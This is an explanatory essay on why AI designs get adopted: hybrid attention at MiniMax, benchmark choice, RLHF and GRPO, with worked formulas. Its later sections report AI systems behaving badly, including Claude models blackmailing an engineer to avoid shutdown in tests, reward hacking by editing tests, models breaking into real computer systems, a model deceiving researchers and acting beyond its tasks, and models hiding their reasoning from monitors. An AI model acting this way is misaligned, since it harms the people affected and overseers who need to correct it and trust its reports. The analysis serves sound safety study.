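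When MiniMax developed Text-01, the hybrid matched full attention on common benchmarks. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which means combining facts from several places in a text. The team built small tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to have caught up. But they did not know whether those tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or whether the hybrid had other undiscovered weaknesses. M1 also had serious problems with numerical precision that the team discovered only during reinforcement learning. Sun's other reason was that the software for linear attention was much less mature.

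MiniMax also tried a less radical change for M2. It took a model with full attention, replaced some of that attention with sliding windows, and continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the results before the final stages of training:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
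| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Retrieving several facts from 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Retrieving several facts from 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translating from a language described in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Translating into that language | 44.8 | 27.2 |

These figures are not direct evidence about linear attention, but they show how a more efficient design can lose ability that popular tests don't measure. Other developers have had better results with sliding windows. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that such hybrids could match or beat full attention if each head could learn to give little or no attention to any token. Sun had already written that the lack of this option did not cause MiniMax's trouble. He attributed the trouble to the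 heads that retrieve details, which he said form early in pretraining and hardly change in later training.

Sun wrote that MiniMax was still working on efficient attention, but some readers concluded that the company had shown it to be a dead end. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), a post by a developer whose own team was betting on hybrids, objected that MiniMax had never said so. In June 2026 the company gave up full attention again, after eight months, when it released M3, which has sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. Unlike its earlier efficient design, however, this one keeps the individual tokens.

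### The benchmark lottery

A leaderboard made from the first four rows of that table would show a tie, but full attention leads by an average of 14 points on the last four. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues called this problem the benchmark lottery in 2021: a method can look better because of the tests researchers happened to choose, much as an idea can win the hardware lottery by suiting the available chips. MiniMax's early hybrids benefited from tests with little long-range reasoning, but the same tests would not have helped a design whose only advantage was on very long texts.

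Harder tests help, but getting a clear answer from them takes a lot of computation, which Sun found ironic in research meant to save it. After further training, full attention beat sliding windows on five of MiniMax's seven agent tests and lost on the other two. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, full attention scored 54.7 percent and sliding windows scored 50.2 percent. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so if we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is about three points, and the 4.5-point gap could be chance. Halving that error would take four times as many attempts, and each attempt is a long agent run.

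Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, proposes that researchers first state what pattern an idea predicts and then design an experiment to look for it, instead of asking whether the total score went up. For linear attention, the prediction would be that recall gets worse once a text contains more facts than the table can hold, which a small laboratory could check. Diaz-Rodriguez hopes such tests would give simple ideas a chance without a large budget. The argument has much in common with Koch and Peterson's complaint about benchmarks. Small tests can check for a predicted failure, but they are much less useful for finding one that nobody has thought of. MiniMax's hybrid, for example, looked fine in small experiments, and its weakness in multi-hop reasoning appeared only at scale.

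### How tools hold a design in place

Sun's account also shows what a developer has to rebuild when the architecture changes. In theory, linear attention takes less computation than full attention once a text reaches a few thousand tokens. But many linear designs are limited by memory traffic even in training, so without very careful programming, the GPU spends much of its time waiting for data.

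Software for serving models to customers is even harder to replace, because engineers have built it around the key-value cache. Each request from an agent repeats all the earlier text and adds a little at the end. The server keeps the keys and values of the repeated text and can reuse them up to the exact token where a new request differs. Linear attention blends all the tokens together in a table, so the server can resume only from points where it saved a copy of the table.

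Speculative decoding is similarly difficult with linear attention. A small, fast component drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. If a guess is wrong, a transformer deletes the last few cache entries, but a linear model has to restore an earlier copy of its table. Linear attention is also more sensitive to rounding. Engineers often store numbers with few digits to save memory, but linear attention rewrites the same table at every token, so the rounding errors can build up.

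Existing software already provides much of this for a model with the usual design. LMSYS, which develops the serving program SGLang, reported in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that SGLang had supported M2 from the day it was released. But running Brumby, a model without ordinary attention, in the popular program llama.cpp required a special build of llama.cpp, according to audreyt's *Brumby 14B Base GGUF*.

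Engineers also build their skills around the popular design. Hooker expects fast code to require ever more specialised knowledge as chips become more varied, and someone who has spent years tuning attention has less to offer a team that has dropped it. Sun remarks that great models attract great engineers to optimise them, an example of Arthur's increasing returns. Chips are the slowest part to change. Hooker reports that a new one makes economic sense only if its use will last more than three years, which discourages manufacturers from designing for an untried architecture. Linear attention can run on the same GPUs as a transformer once someone has written the routines, so it doesn't need a new chip.

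Sun thought the software problems looked solvable, and the hybrids of 2026 suggest that Sun was right. Alibaba released a hybrid, Qwen3-Next, a month before M2 came out, and the makers of Kimi and GLM had released hybrids too by August 2026. These companies process long texts for paying customers, so they profit directly from a cheaper design and can afford to build the tools. They are the kind of sponsor that Liebowitz and Margolis say can break a lock-in.

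### Converting a trained model

A developer can also avoid much of the cost of training. In October 2025 Manifest AI released Brumby-14B, which replaces attention with a mechanism called power retention. Power retention raises each score to a fixed power, instead of raising *e* to the power of the score as a transformer does. The result, like the kernel (*x*·*z*)², equals a dot product in a larger space, so the model can use a fixed-size table much bigger than the one in ordinary linear attention.

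Manifest AI made Brumby by taking the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, swapping the attention mechanism and continuing training. According to the model's description, *Brumby 14B Base*, this took 60 hours on 32 H100 GPUs and cost $4,000, compared with about $200,000 to train a model of this size from scratch. Brumby scored 0.88 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Qwen3-14B scored 0.84. It also scored higher on the harder MATH (0.62 to 0.54), but lower on the science questions of ARC (0.89 to 0.94).

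This is good evidence that a developer can change a model's architecture without paying to retrain it from scratch. The $4,000 excludes what Alibaba had spent on the original model, and the better mathematics scores may come more from the new training data than from the new mechanism. The tests also used only short contexts, and MiniMax's converted models did well on those too but fell behind at 128,000 tokens.

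Sun pointed out that nobody can pick out all the important retrieval heads by hand, and other methods address this problem. Tan and colleagues describe one in which the developer first trains a fully linear copy of a model to imitate the original. The developer then restores ordinary attention in one layer at a time, measures how much closer this brings the copy's predictions to the original's, and keeps attention where it helps most. Another method, DuoAttention, gives each head an adjustable mixture of full attention and a kind that uses fewer resources, and trains the mixtures to change the model's output as little as possible. The heads that still depend on full attention keep it. Converting a model in these ways reduces the cost of training, but the developer still needs new routines and new serving software.

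### A bet on the transformer

The computer scientist Jonathan Frankle has a public bet with Sasha Rush, another computer scientist, that a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Forecasters have mostly sided with Frankle. A very similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art...* (2024), stood at 98 percent in November 2025, though only 19 people had answered it. Metaculus had shown 72 percent in October 2024 and 90 percent in February 2025.

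Manifold's market on the wager itself, *Is attention all you need?*, gave lower odds, at 64 percent in April 2026. The wording may be part of the reason, since traders have argued about whether a hybrid such as Jamba counts as a transformer. Six of the eleven leading open-weight models in September had no linear-attention layers, and the other five still used attention to look up individual tokens. Frankle therefore seems likely to win unless the judges read "Transformer-like" very narrowly. One trader stopped betting against the transformer because they expected researchers to lose interest in new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. A new architecture could also be less safe than the transformer, for instance if a model no longer wrote out its reasoning in text that people can read.

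## Learning from human feedback: a safety method that became standard

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the closest precedent for a safety-motivated design succeeding. Safety researchers helped to develop it, whereas nobody proposed the transformer or diffusion models to make AI safer. RLHF became a standard stage in training language models, but it also made products better, so it is hard to tell how much safety contributed to its success.

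### Goals that are easy to recognise and hard to write down

A programmer who wants to train a robot to scramble an egg by RL has to express the goal as a formula based on the robot's sensors. A simple formula often rewards behaviour the programmer didn't want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) linked this problem to concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from people's values. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, asked people to compare examples of behaviour, trained a second network to predict their choices, and used its predictions as the reward.

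The researchers tested this method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games, and hid the true score from the agent. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one in three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons per robot task, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat ordinary RL because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1 percent of what the agent did. The group estimated that an Atari game cost about $36 for labour at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing.

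They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. It isn't clear how to write a formula for a good backflip.

The method worked less well when the group gathered comparisons only at the start of training, because the agent later reached situations that the reward network had learned little about. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally endlessly. The group therefore collected comparisons throughout training.

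### From comparisons to a language model

Researchers next used the method to train language models on narrow tasks such as summarising. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to general requests. The OpenAI team started from GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers written by about 40 contractors, then applied RLHF in three steps.

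1. **Collect comparisons.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs.
2. **Fit a reward model.** This is a language model that reads a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and outputs a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). For each pair, with preferred answer *y*₁ and rejected answer *y*₂, the loss is −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ converts the difference into a probability.
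3. **Train the language model by RL.** The model writes an answer and receives *r*(*x*, *y*) − β · log(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)). Here π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, and π₀ is the probability that it gave before RL began.

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer a 2 and the other a 1. It then predicts that people prefer the first answer with probability σ(2 − 1), or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

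The second term in step 3 penalizes the language model for drifting from its starting point. The reward model is reliable only for answers like those people have compared, so without a penalty the language model could drift toward strange answers that happen to score well, much as the Pong agent did. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. If training has made an answer 1,000 times more likely, the penalty is 0.02 × ln 1,000, or about 0.14.

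### What OpenAI gained and what it cost

Contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. Most of the test prompts came from people using early versions of InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3. A separate group of contractors, who had not produced training data, had similar preferences.

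Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second). Training the largest InstructGPT model to imitate the example answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RL took 60, together less than 2 percent of the compute used for pretraining. These figures exclude the contractors' work and the experimental runs, but Ouyang and colleagues considered the total cost modest compared with that of pretraining.

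InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, a term for whatever performance, money or time a developer loses by making a system safer. They reduced it by mixing the two kinds of training. At each step, the model learned from the reward and also from predicting ordinary pretraining text. These are the scores of the largest models when the prompt included a few worked examples:

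| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF only | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The remedy worked less well when the prompt had no examples. On DROP, RLHF lowered the score from 27.5 to 13.1, and adding the pretraining text raised it only to 15.2. Adding the text also roughly doubled the time that RL took. Strengthening the drift penalty, which would have been simpler, did not restore the lost scores in tests on the smallest model, even when the penalty was 100 times larger.

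Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax, and that a tax gives people a reason to use the unaligned model instead. For OpenAI's customers, however, the tax was effectively negative, because the aligned model did what they asked and scored a few points lower on tests of skills they seldom used.

### Why other developers adopted it

RLHF changed only the training objective, and only in a final stage, so developers could keep the model they had paid to pretrain. They had to hire contractors and learn to run RL on a language model, which can be unstable, but they could try RLHF on an existing model and go back to the original if it failed. In *Three seasons of RL*, Lambert and Gilbert describe this as RL used as a tool, whereas earlier it had served as a metaphor for general intelligence.

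The benefit was also easy to see when developers tested models on customers' prompts. A laboratory that judged RLHF by the standard tests would have concluded that it made GPT-3 worse. But only about 18 percent of the prompts from OpenAI's customers asked for the classification or question answering that those tests measure, while about 57 percent asked for open-ended writing or ideas. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of standard tasks rewritten as instructions, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly four times out of five. Developers of a safer design would lack this kind of evidence if customers didn't notice its benefits.

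RLHF took about five years to get from simulated robots to InstructGPT, and then spread much faster. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, in November 2022, and Anthropic and Meta released chat models trained with RLHF in 2023. Researchers carried the method between companies. Dario Amodei, for example, worked on the 2017 experiments and later co-founded Anthropic.

### How far it made models safer

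On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. Its language was less toxic than GPT-3's only when the prompt asked for respectful language. With such prompts, its average toxicity, scored automatically from 0 to 1, was 0.20, compared with 0.23 for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for neither respectful nor offensive language, the two scored the same. When it asked for offensive language, InstructGPT scored 0.40 and GPT-3 scored 0.29.

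This is because Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to put helpfulness first when comparing answers for training. The model learned to follow instructions, including harmful ones, and gave shoplifting tips when asked. Developers later used the same technique to train models to refuse such requests. RLHF therefore gives developers more control over a model's behaviour, and the model's safety depends on what they reward.

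It also depends on the people who compare the answers. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistake or praising weak work. Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two answers 60 percent of the time. The reward model fits their choices best by scoring the flattering answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. RL favours whichever answer scores higher, so the model can end up flattering people much more than 60 percent of the time. With β at 0.02 and the drift penalty as the only restraint, training to the mathematical optimum would multiply the odds of the flattering answer by *e* to the power 0.4/0.02, which is in the hundreds of millions. Real training stops long before that, but it can still turn the raters' slight preference for flattery into a strong tendency in the model.

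Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspected this was one reason InstructGPT hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. Yoshua Bengio, who wants to replace this kind of training, worries that an AI trained to please people may learn to deceive them.

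Developers can reduce sycophancy once they have a way to measure it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including sycophancy and deception. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one GPU. The best methods reduced the failures significantly, largely preserved the model's general ability, and beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The alignment tax now seems low for failures with a public benchmark. There is much less evidence about failures that nobody can yet measure.

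### Whether it hastened commercial AI

Some safety researchers think RLHF did harm by making language models profitable sooner, which drew in money and competitors and left less time to solve harder safety problems. OpenAI's results support the claim that RLHF made models profitable sooner. Ouyang and colleagues reported that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did, and recommended it as the more cost-effective investment.

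Christiano answered the critics in 2023, arguing that RLHF added little to companies' income at the time, since imitating good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He also argued that holding it back might have hidden what models could do and led to a more sudden jump in their abilities later. He added that researchers need a basic method working before they can study its failures, and that many of the more ambitious safety proposals use the same components.

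The claim about imitation looks too strong. About 73 percent of the time, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to a model of the same size that had only imitated example answers. It is more plausible that companies would have found RLHF by themselves, given how much their customers liked the result, though nobody can say how much later. But if companies would soon have adopted RLHF for commercial reasons, it is a weaker precedent, because its success is little evidence of whether they would adopt a design that was safer but no more useful.

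### How well the training carries over

RLHF is now one stage of training among several. Some developers have replaced many of the human comparisons with a model's judgements, or train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. They have also added RL on tasks whose results can be checked, and they write down the behaviour they want. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values the company intends its Claude models to have and plays a central part in their training, although Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always live up to it.

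Safety training that had been enough for chatbots was not enough for agents. In tests with invented scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's safety training was largely to blame. Nearly all of it was RLHF on ordinary chats that included no tool use. As an agent, the model tended to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI. It behaved worse when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

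The group tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 percent of tests across three kinds of scenario. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 percent. Choosing the examples with the reward model from RLHF helped even less, apparently because that model was also unreliable at scoring agents' behavior. When the examples included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and nearly tripling the amount of this data lowered it to about 1 percent.

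The group's most efficient remedy was to train the model on chats unlike the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. This worked as well as training on the largest set of scenarios resembling the test, with 28 times less data, and the model also did better in a broader audit. Training on the test-like scenarios had not improved the audit results, so it risked hiding the problem without fixing it. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefits of such training lasted through later RL.

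Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found further evidence in *Model Spec Midtraining* that examples alone don't fully determine a model's values. They trained models on documents about the intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could still end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Developers can therefore use these documents to influence a model's values, but they can't infer its values from the alignment data alone.

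These experiments used a limited set of tests, and Kutasov and colleagues did not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. In November 2025 an Anthropic researcher judged most current models to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). By December 2026 the company's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, had a less favourable view of current training. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes alignment training that often generalises poorly, and attempts to shape Claude's character that often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's team is working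 on tools that inspect a model's internal activity, both because of these failures and because newer models can solve more problems without writing out reasoning that a person could check.

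## How reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became standard

RLHF depends on a reward model, and a language model trained against one for long enough can learn to exploit its mistakes. In mathematics and programming, developers can often use a program that checks the result instead. OpenAI showed in September 2024 how much this could improve a language model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a working method four months later. Other developers adopted it within months, and any safer design now has to compete with agents trained this way.

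### Rewarding answers that beat the group average

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced the method that DeepSeek uses, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In its simplest form, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

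*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Here *rᵢ* is the reward for answer *i*, and *Aᵢ* is its advantage. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the question is to find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and the model's four answers are 210, 200, 210 and 190. The correct sum is 210, so the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1. If only the first answer were right, its advantage would be +1.73 and the others would each have −0.58. If all four were right or all four were wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question.

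The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. If a model solves a problem 15.6 percent of the time, a group of 16 answers will include at least one correct answer 93 percent of the time. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer falls to 0.16 percent, and nearly all the computation is wasted. This is one reason developers could not skip pretraining.

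GRPO also has two safeguards. The first removes the benefit of changing a token's probability by more than a set factor in one update. The second is a small penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, as in RLHF. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on solving mathematics problems with software tools, uses only the first.

Developers had usually trained language models with an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It uses an extra network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the eventual reward from each point in an answer. That prediction is difficult when the reward arrives only at the end. GRPO uses the group average instead, which cuts the number of large networks in memory from three to two, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). But it usually needs many more answers to each question.

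The first results were modest. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained by large-scale RL to write a long chain of thought (its reasoning in text) before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems with a single attempt at each. The earlier GPT-4o solved 12 percent according to the announcement's main text, or 9.3 percent according to its appendix. In programming contests, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th. OpenAI published very little about how it had trained o1.

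DeepSeek published much more. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes applying GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. The model earned reward for producing a correct final answer or code that passed a set of tests, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. The DeepSeek team called the result R1-Zero, and then built a more polished model, R1.

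| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, most common of several answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% (64 answers) |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% (64 answers) |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% (64 answers) |
| DeepSeek's model before RL | 15.6% | – |
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 86.7% (16 answers) |
| R1 | 79.8% | – |

As training went on, R1-Zero's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model rechecked earlier steps more often. When the team doubled the maximum answer length late in training, length and accuracy both jumped. So part of the improvement comes from using more computation on each answer. Developers accepted the extra computation, much as image developers had accepted the slow generation of diffusion models.

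R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model did poorly at ordinary requests. To make R1, the team alternated RL with training on examples, and added rewards from models that judged helpfulness and safety. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a general request over another model's, R1-Zero scored 24.7 and R1 87.6. The AIME score rose by only two points. RL on checkable tasks thus supplemented preference training rather than replacing it.

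Guo and colleagues also rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language so that people could follow it. This slightly lowered its performance, which is a small alignment tax.

### Why others followed so quickly

By March 2025, the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* had described SWE-RL, which used GRPO to train a model to repair software. *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning* (June 2025) cites Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B and DAPO, an open-source system for running RL on language models.

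Like RLHF, the new method changed only the training objective, and only after pretraining, so developers could try it with the models and chips they already had. DeepSeek had published its formula, many of its settings, and R1's weights, so other groups could skip much of the trial and error. It also released smaller models trained to imitate R1's reasoning, and groups that could not afford large-scale RL could start from one of those.

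Benchmarks helped too, because problems with answers that a program can check are easy to use in a benchmark and easy to train on. An AIME answer, for example, is a number, so a program can check it. Developers could see the score rise during training and report the same kind of score when they published. When people compared answers, o1-preview, an early version of o1, beat GPT-4o by a large margin on data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some writing tasks. A leaderboard of mathematics and programming problems would not have shown that weakness, much as the tests MiniMax first used did not show its hybrids' weakness in long-range reasoning.

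Early safety results did not discourage adoption either. OpenAI taught o1-preview to reason about its safety rules before answering. On StrongREJECT, which tests how well models resist trick prompts meant to get harmful answers, o1-preview scored 0.84, compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o. OpenAI also hoped to monitor models by reading their reasoning, and decided not to train that reasoning to look acceptable because a model might then hide what it was doing.

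The main new work was building tasks. For 7,655 programming contest problems, DeepSeek had another model write programs that generated test cases, then filtered the cases using solutions already known to be right or wrong. jbetker (2025) argued in *The Paradigm*, a March blog post, that only two obstacles remained to training a system for any task: letting the model interact with the world in enough detail, and reliably measuring whether it had succeeded.

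### How much computation goes to RL

At first, RL used only a small share of training computation. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers. If every answer had reached its length limit, they would have totaled 211 billion tokens, about 1.4 percent of the 14.8 trillion used for pretraining. Each token takes more computation in RL, because the model has to write it before training on it, but RL's share would still be only a few percent.

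Developers had good reason to use more computation for RL. OpenAI reported that o1's AIME score rose steadily as that computation increased exponentially. In July 2025 xAI announced that it had run RL for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. The leading developers have since published little about how they divide computation between pretraining and RL, so RL's share in 2026 is uncertain, though it is almost certainly far higher than it was for R1-Zero.

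### From single answers to long tasks

To train an agent, developers apply the same method to a whole sequence of actions. The model writes a command, software runs it and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues. At the end, a program checks whether the task is complete. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* describes a version of GRPO in which every step in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an attempt at fixing a bug takes 40 commands and passes the tests, training makes all 40 more likely, including any that did nothing useful.

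Over many attempts, training tends to have little net effect on useless commands, because they appear in failures about as often as in successes. But it makes the model more likely to repeat commands that helped it pass, even if the developer would have objected to them.

R1 could not use tools such as search engines, and DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long. SWE-RL avoided this delay by rewarding repairs that resembled the ones human programmers had made, though a good repair that looked different could receive a low reward. The trained model solved 41.0 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the best result for a medium-sized model at the time. In May 2025, *DeepDiver* used GRPO to train a model to search the open web. By then, according to jbetker, leading laboratories were also using RL to teach models to write research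 reports and operate computers.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns reward in a way its developer did not intend, for example by altering the tests it is supposed to pass. OpenAI saw some reward hacking in o1. Guo and colleagues used programs to check reasoning tasks because, in their experience, models learned to exploit reward models during large-scale RL. When they trained R1 on general requests, where no program could judge the answers, they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

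A program is harder to fool than a reward model, but it checks only what its author thought of. GRPO can also turn a single successful cheat into a habit. Suppose a software task cannot be solved honestly because of a fault, and one of 16 attempts passes by editing the tests. The average reward is 1/16, so the cheating attempt has an advantage of 3.9, the highest that any answer can get in a group of that size. If half the group had passed, each success would have had an advantage of 1. GRPO can therefore reinforce cheating on a broken task more strongly than honest work on a sound one.

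Developers have to find such tasks before they can remove them, and better models are better at spotting gaps in tests. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it was again working to fix or remove training tasks that encourage bad behaviour.

### The failures of 2026

Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, including records from reinforcement learning, and found no other incidents as serious.

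In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in its September assessment. In the most serious case, involving Claude Mythos 5, researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence by itself, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

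Anthropic concluded that its models had two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that the models had worked together, hidden evidence or pursued goals beyond the assigned task. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its products. But Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed faults this serious. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated.

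OpenAI had similar trouble. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the company was slowing the release of a model called Astra because of possible cybersecurity risks. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed the decision, and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes its explanation that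 the model fell short on safety.

A developer that cancels a finished model loses the money it spent on training and the income it expected. Before OpenAI cancelled its model, unsafe behaviour had mostly harmed people other than the developer. But OpenAI gave up only that model and kept the method that produced it.

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said RL contributed to the problem, because more capable models get better at gaming their rewards, including by getting around safety measures. They also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought researchers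 could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Because the sources are anonymous, we can't tell how many employees share their view. A researcher named Marks made a similar point publicly in September, saying that developers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Fortune, 2026).

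### Whether the training recipe is to blame

In September 2026, Bengio hypothesised in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that these failures follow from the way developers train their models. In his account, a model learns in pretraining to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, so it picks up patterns of goal-directed behaviour. RL then makes whatever behaviour earned reward more likely. After training, the system still behaves as if rewards were coming, although it no longer receives any. Bengio uses "seeking" as shorthand for this behaviour and makes no claim about what the system feels or intends.

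On this account, we can predict an agent's behaviour by asking what would best achieve the goals that training rewarded. That would explain flattery, and attempts to stay in operation or gain control over resources, which help with almost any goal. Agents whose goals overlap have reason to cooperate. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding actions that work, including harmful ones. Bengio therefore expects that misbehaviour could become more severe as models improve, unless developers change the principles of training. He proposes Scientist AI as a different framework.

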